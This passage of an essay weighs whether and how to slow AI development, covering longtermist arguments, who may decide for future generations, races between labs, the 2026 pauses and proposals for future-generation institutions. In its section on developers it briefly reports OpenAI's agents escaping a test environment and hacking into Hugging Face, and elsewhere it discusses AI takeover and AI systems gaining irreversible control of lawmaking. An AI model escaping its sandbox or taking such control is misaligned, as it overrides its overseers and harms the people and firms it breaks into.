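She calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions, no clear way to weigh them, and no reason to assume they cancel out. Publishing a new safety technique could make AI less dangerous, but it could also give companies the confidence to release stronger systems sooner. Clarke and Whittlestone describe similarly opposed effects on relations between countries. AI might help governments negotiate and keep treaties, or it might make nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy, which could tempt a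 country to strike first.

Suppose the best anyone can say about a pause is that its effect on extinction risk lies somewhere between an increase of one percentage point and a reduction of three. With $10^{14}$ future lives at stake, the expected effect would lie between a trillion lives lost and three trillion saved. A larger future population would not help settle whether to pause, because it would make both numbers larger. A planner could use the midpoint, but she may have no good reason to choose it, and her range includes only the effects that someone has thought of.

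Complex cluelessness is a serious problem for broad policies such as "speed up AI" or "slow down AI", but less so for narrower ones. Few people can think of a plausible way that testing whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen would make extinction more likely, although it might.

### Tarsney's model of effects that fade

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) estimates how long effects would need to last for the far future to matter most. It compares two ways to spend \$1 million. One helps people now and produces about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other raises the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years by about 2 in 100 trillion.

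He then assumes that each year has a probability $r$ of an event that cancels the difference. Humanity might survive now but die out later from something else, for example, or another civilization might replace it after extinction. If people stay on Earth and civilization is worth about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the long-term project does more good when

$$\frac{2\times10^{-14}\times6\times10^{9}}{r}>10{,}000$$

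This requires $r$ to be below about 1 in 83 million a year, so the effect would have to last 83 million years on average. If people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and $r$ only has to be below about 1 in 7,400 a year. At the constant 20% risk per century in one of Thorstad's examples, $r$ would be about 1 in 450 a year, and the long-term project would be the worse choice in both cases.

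Tarsney thinks people should also allow for uncertainty about $r$. In the space version, an effect that lasts ten times as long does about 10,000 times as much good. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance that effects last ten times as long as the threshold therefore gives the long-term project about ten times the expected value of the alternative. He concludes that longtermism does well if people simply maximize expected value. On some reasonable views of the world, however, he finds that it does so only because of tiny chances of enormous benefits.

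These thresholds are strict mostly because \$1 million changes so little. Governments can have much more influence. Suppose that delaying AI by a year raises the chance that people keep control of their laws by one percentage point, and that self-government is worth a tenth of a year of life to each of 8 billion people every year. The delay then gains the equivalent of 8 million years of life for each year the effect lasts. It causes at most 62 million deaths, a loss of about 2.5 billion years of life at 40 years each. The gain exceeds the loss if the effect lasts more than 310 years. Except for the limit on deaths, these numbers are invented, and some people would reject any exchange rate between self-government and years of life. But the example shows that a large decision can depend on future generations even if its effects fade within a few centuries.

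### Extinction and lock-in as exceptions

Longtermists usually reply that some effects do not fade. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that people can predictably improve the long-term future by reducing the risk of extinction and guiding the development of AI. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it makes a difference for as long as humanity then survives.

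MacAskill thinks human extinction might not leave this part of the universe permanently without civilization. If humans died out but other mammals survived, he gives a better-than-even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Using 50% for both, there is a 75% chance that another civilization would replace ours. If those civilizations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would do only a quarter as much for the far future as longtermists often assume. Both probabilities are guesses, and someone who cares about humanity in particular would not accept another civilization as a substitute.

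His point about an AI takeover is stronger. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilization of its own, so anyone who says a takeover would be bad for the far future must judge that a human civilization would be better than an AI one. Anyone who makes that judgement accepts that people can predict something about how good different lasting futures would be. They cannot then dismiss the effects of a permanent dictatorship just because prediction is difficult.

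It is easier to predict that a regime nobody can correct would be dangerous than to predict which constitution would be best for the next million years. The founders of such a regime will probably have made some serious mistake. But Finnveden and colleagues caution that preventing a bad lock-in may itself require something permanent, such as protected human rights. They suggest institutions that are stable except for a few accepted sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection.

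### Choices that people can take back

Whether people can undo a choice is separate from whether its effects last. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot take them back, but the copies may hardly matter in ten years if better models have replaced them. If someone uses a copy to design a pathogen that kills millions of people, though, that harm is permanent even if the model becomes outdated.

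A release schedule is easier to change. A company that plans to release a model in March can wait until June, or release it to a few hospitals and then stop. Even so, the schedule could have lasting effects if it led competitors to start a race. The Navy's choice of a submarine reactor was an ordinary purchasing decision, but it shaped civilian nuclear power for decades.

A regulator should therefore consider both a decision and what people are likely to build on it. Requiring a safety test before weights are published makes sense even if most published models turn out to be harmless, because nobody can recall a harmful one after publication. For a model that a company runs on its own computers, the regulator could allow an earlier release and rely more on monitoring, as long as the company can actually switch the model off.

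A series of steps can become irreversible even if people could have undone each one when they took it. A government might let AI draft its laws, then enforce them, and later choose the judges. Parliament could go back to writing laws itself after the first step, but after the last it might have no staff who knew how and no court or police force willing to carry out its decision. Requiring a vote every four years to renew the AI's powers would help only if people could still make the AI obey the result.

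## Who may decide for future generations

When analysis leaves a value judgement open in a decision about AI development, the outcome can depend on who makes that judgement. In one version of Jones's model, people with average incomes would reject an AI that people with half that income would run, although both groups agree on all the facts and use the same formula.

Who should decide depends on why analysis can't settle the question. If the analysis only needs ethical inputs, a legislature could choose the discount rate and the value of a life, then leave the rest to economists. If self-government and years of life have no common measure, even a very wise person has no correct answer to find, and the main way to defend a decision is to point to how it was made. If AI changes the standards people use to judge it, whoever decides is also choosing some of the values by which people will later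 judge the decision.

### Experts, developers, markets, voters and trustees

It doesn't follow that voters should decide. Most people can't tell whether a safety test is any good, and democracies already let central banks set interest rates and medical regulators approve drugs. But legislators usually give these experts a goal, such as low inflation, and no legislature seems to have told AI experts what risk of extinction is acceptable. Expertise may not help to set that limit, since the discounting experts Drupp and colleagues surveyed knew the same literature and still disagreed about how much future wellbeing should count.

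Developers know their own systems best and can act fastest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, faster than any parliament could have. Amodei also thinks that careful companies can improve the others. When a safety practice attracts new recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

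Developers collect the revenue, but everyone shares the risk. Amodei himself writes, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

An advantage of markets is that people don't need to agree on what AI is for. Buyers pay for the systems they want, and competition makes it harder for one group to impose its values on everyone else. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* makes a similar argument for competition. Courts can also make developers pay if their AI harms someone.

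Pressure from customers and lawsuits works much better for preventing bad legal advice than for preventing extinction. If each life is valued at \$10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of \$80 quadrillion, and a company worth \$1 trillion could lose at most 1/80,000 of that. Its owners would die too, but that gives them no more reason to be careful than anyone else has. People not yet born can't apply this pressure, because they can't buy anything or sue anyone.

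Voting gives people who bear the risk an equal say. Those who lose the vote may still accept the result as fair, and they can try to vote the government out later. One practical objection is that legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. A more basic objection is that elections leave out most of the people affected. A vote in the United States would exclude the roughly 96% of the world's population who are not American, as well as everyone not yet born.

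Trustees could speak for the unborn, as guardians speak for young children. A trustee would have a duty to raise future people's interests when everyone else had a reason to forget them. But the people she represents could never correct or dismiss her, and she would have to guess what they want. Two honest trustees could disagree. One might argue for delaying AI because extinction would be the worst outcome for future people, while the other might argue for speed because people in 2100 would want medicine to have had more time to advance.

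### The charge that the present dominates the future

The political theorist Dennis Thompson uses the term "presentism" for democracy's bias toward people alive now. A person living in 2026 can vote, protest and lobby over a decision made that year, but someone born in 2080 cannot. Critics call this domination because one generation, however generous, has power over later ones that cannot resist it or hold it to account.

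Some power over future generations is unavoidable. People born in 2080 will have the same power over people born in 2180, so it can't be wrong merely to live earlier and make decisions that affect later people. The objection is much stronger when later people cannot revise the decision, as when it causes an extinction. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years. A license for an AI system could expire in the same way.

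Thompson suggests that living citizens should act as trustees of later citizens' ability to govern themselves. Living citizens would then not have to guess what later citizens will want. This is a good answer to the problem of the two trustees, and it would rule out Cures, the future in which AI systems make the laws and no election can overrule them. But it ranks self-government above 25 extra years of life, which is a disputed value judgement. It also gives little help in deciding about a ten-year delay if democracy would survive either way.

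### Whether competition leaves anything to decide

All these proposals assume that somebody can decide. A technological determinist would deny this. A more plausible objection is that people do make choices, but competition puts them at a disadvantage unless they choose to go faster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as in this position. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company.

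| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both slowed down.

Now suppose racing alone is so dangerous that it scores 2 instead of 4. A company would then prefer to slow down if it were sure its rival would too. Inspections alone could solve this problem by letting each company see what the other is doing. In the original game, a company would cheat even if it trusted its rival, so inspectors would need the power to punish it.

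It is unclear which game the companies are playing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That fits the second game, but any company would like people to think it lacks only assurance. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but thezvi says the evaluators have not received full access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

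A laboratory experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, published in 2014, suggests that partial agreements may not be enough. Groups of five people took money from a shared pool, which refilled for the next group only if they left enough in it. When people decided individually, they almost always exhausted the pool, mainly because a minority took far too much. The pool lasted when each group voted and everyone had to accept the median amount, but not when the vote bound only some members. Small payments to volunteers are very different from the profits of AI companies, but the companies' problem has the same structure.

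Governments also help determine how strong the competition is, and so how far it sets the pace of AI. They control exports of advanced chips and decide whether rival companies may legally agree to slow down. For this reason, Amodei points out, some useful agreements between companies would need government support.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' behavior in 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks from stronger models. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

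Tests of a new OpenAI model, Astra, showed large advances in hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of ability. It slowed Astra's development and delayed its release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

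After a short delay, OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and four days later it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It planned to limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic is putting off training its next model and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, The Straits Times reported.

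So developers can hold back when they could continue. But these pauses lasted weeks, and the companies cited security and control, not the claims of future generations. OpenAI's rules, first published in 2023, also required the company to slow Astra down until it had the right safeguards. This suggests that companies restrain themselves more easily if they write the rule before they know what they will have to give up to follow it. The companies still decided for themselves when the safeguards were good enough.

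Anthropic's waiting period shows how competition may limit voluntary restraint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider making every company wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic now makes itself wait. Fear of falling behind would explain the gap, though Anthropic also says its own wait could grow.

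Several years earlier, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way around this problem in *Coordinated pausing*. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI tested, paused and resumed much as the proposal describes, but no agreement required its rivals to pause.

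Biologists had managed a joint pause half a century earlier. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer viruses or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments.

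Asilomar shows that a whole field can pause experiments without a law, but conditions were much easier than they are for advanced AI. The pause lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and no company had invested billions of dollars in them. The scientists also narrowed the discussion by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

The next year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a moratorium on some of this research at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, heard evidence for several months and recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. The case is a useful precedent for ordinary people judging a technical risk, although the residents did not have to weigh that risk against the loss of a cure for most diseases.

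### What people have demanded

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the best-known call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The full text, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the signatories were not asking for a temporary pause like the one campaigners sought in 2023.

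The two conditions are separate, since scientists could agree that a system was safe and the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people did not want AI to run their governments. The signatories therefore assume that nobody may impose such a risk, or such a future, without wide consent. The ban continues for as long as experts disagree, which implies that the signatories also consider a mistaken launch worse than a mistaken delay. The statement does not specify which public has to agree or how strongly. Even if everyone alive in 2030 agreed, people born later would have had no say.

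The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

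The letter's argument rests on option value. People who want to slow AI development now and people who hope that will never be necessary can both want the ability to do so. This modest premise probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, but it leaves open who should use that ability and when. The Institute for Progress similarly recommends that the US government and China jointly develop guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

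Amodei's September essay goes further and asks companies to slow down, again on option-value grounds. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI safer. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

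His values are less cautious than those behind the proposed ban. He gives great weight to cures that people now alive could receive, and he thinks it would be terrible to let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which is narrower than a say in whether companies build it.

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. It's a good question because it separates whether a pause is feasible from whether it is desirable. If Amodei said yes, competition would be his main objection to a pause. If he said no, he would have to defend the risk by pointing to AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

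OpenAI's November essay, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company, is based on the value of human control. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape people's control if it became too much smarter than they are, so they want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. They would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity give up control over its own future. On this premise, longer lives could not justify a future like Cures.

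Altman says in an essay that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay leaves the limits to an agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. Altman also doesn't say who would check that companies kept to the limits. Amodei would give the law more power, including the power to block a model's training or release.

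Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump seems to put national advantage first. His refusal also depends on the factual claim that the race has a winner. If a system that nobody could control killed people in every country, it would not matter which country had built it. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

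The administration has accepted some precautions. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents and an accord that encourages companies to give evaluators access. Neither measure limits the pace of development.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, and have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead asked the companies to agree immediately on a joint pacing framework. They wrote that coordinated efforts like this were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. It is odd for elected lawmakers to ask companies for restraint, but a single state can do little about an international race.

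### Institutions for people not yet born

Governments have created some institutions to protect future people. In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take later generations' interests into account. They plan to review their progress in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding, gives no court or official the power to enforce it, and mentions new technologies only in general terms. The Global Digital Compact, a separate agreement adopted the same day, led to a scientific panel and a regular international dialogue on AI, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

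Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review how public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions and recommend changes. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to, so the commissioner has influence but no veto. In 2019, the Welsh first minister rejected a £1.4 billion motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though he gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons.

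The commissioner can advise Welsh public bodies on how they use AI, but has no authority over the companies that develop it. No formal review under the law seems to have dealt with advanced AI.

Germany's constitutional court has much more power. In March 2021 it ruled on a climate law that set targets only up to 2030. The court found that the law allowed so many emissions before then that people might later have to make drastic cuts, which would restrict nearly every part of their lives. It therefore required parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Parliament soon did so. It also raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

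The German court's idea that one generation may not use up the freedom of the next fits AI lock-in well, but the court protected the rights of people who were already alive, some of them very young. The constitution makes the state responsible for future generations, but that duty concerns nature and gives unborn people no enforceable rights. The court could also use estimates of how much carbon Germany had left to emit, while nobody can measure in the same way how much self-government is left. No German ruling appears to have applied this reasoning to the development of advanced AI.

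Trustees with strong powers may not last. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could delay bills by demanding time to comment on them. When his term ended, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Members complained about its cost and interference. The present generation creates these institutions and can remove them, so they protect future people only as long as the present generation is willing.

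### Asking people to speak for the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has tried to make people more willing to consider future generations through a method he calls "future design", in which some participants in a discussion imagine that they belong to a later generation and speak on its behalf.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2017. Groups of three played one after another, each representing a generation. In the version Saijo describes, the first group could take \$36 or \$27 to divide among its members. If it took \$36, both amounts fell by \$9 for the next group, which had to choose between \$27 and \$18. If it took \$27, the next group had the same choice it had been given.

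In some groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of later generations. About 60% of these groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the others. The difference is large for such a simple change, but some participants may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted. The setting also matters, as rural groups in a later experiment in Bangladesh chose the sustainable option much more often than groups in the capital.

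Residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, used the method to help plan the town's future. Some groups planned as present-day residents, while others imagined living there in 2060. The present-day and 2060 groups then negotiated a joint list of measures, more than half of which came from the 2060 groups. The exercise shows that the method can influence a real plan, but it does not show that people in 2060 will like the result.

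AI would be a harder test of this method than the laboratory game, in which everyone knows that the smaller payment is better for later groups. Someone speaking for the people of 2060 in a debate about AI could sincerely ask for faster cures or for more safety research. Nobody seems to have tried the method on the decision whether to build advanced AI, and the method would not settle how much weight the imagined generation should get.

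### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most Americans would rather develop AI slowly. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the current fast and unregulated approach, according to a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The exact figures warrant some caution because the institute campaigns for a ban and "proven safe" is an easy condition to support. But in a Gallup survey from the same year, about 80% of respondents also wanted rules for AI safety, even if that meant slower development.

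Someone can want AI to go slowly without wanting a say in it. They might want a strict regulator, for example, but have no wish to vote on superintelligence. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That is closer to wanting a say, but we can't infer from it who they think should decide whether anyone builds superintelligence.

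These questions also leave out what people would have to give up. A woman who wants companies to wait until AI is safe might change her mind if the delay meant her father would die of a disease AI could have cured. A man who wants cures quickly might change his mind if he learned that the launch had a one-in-five chance of killing his children.
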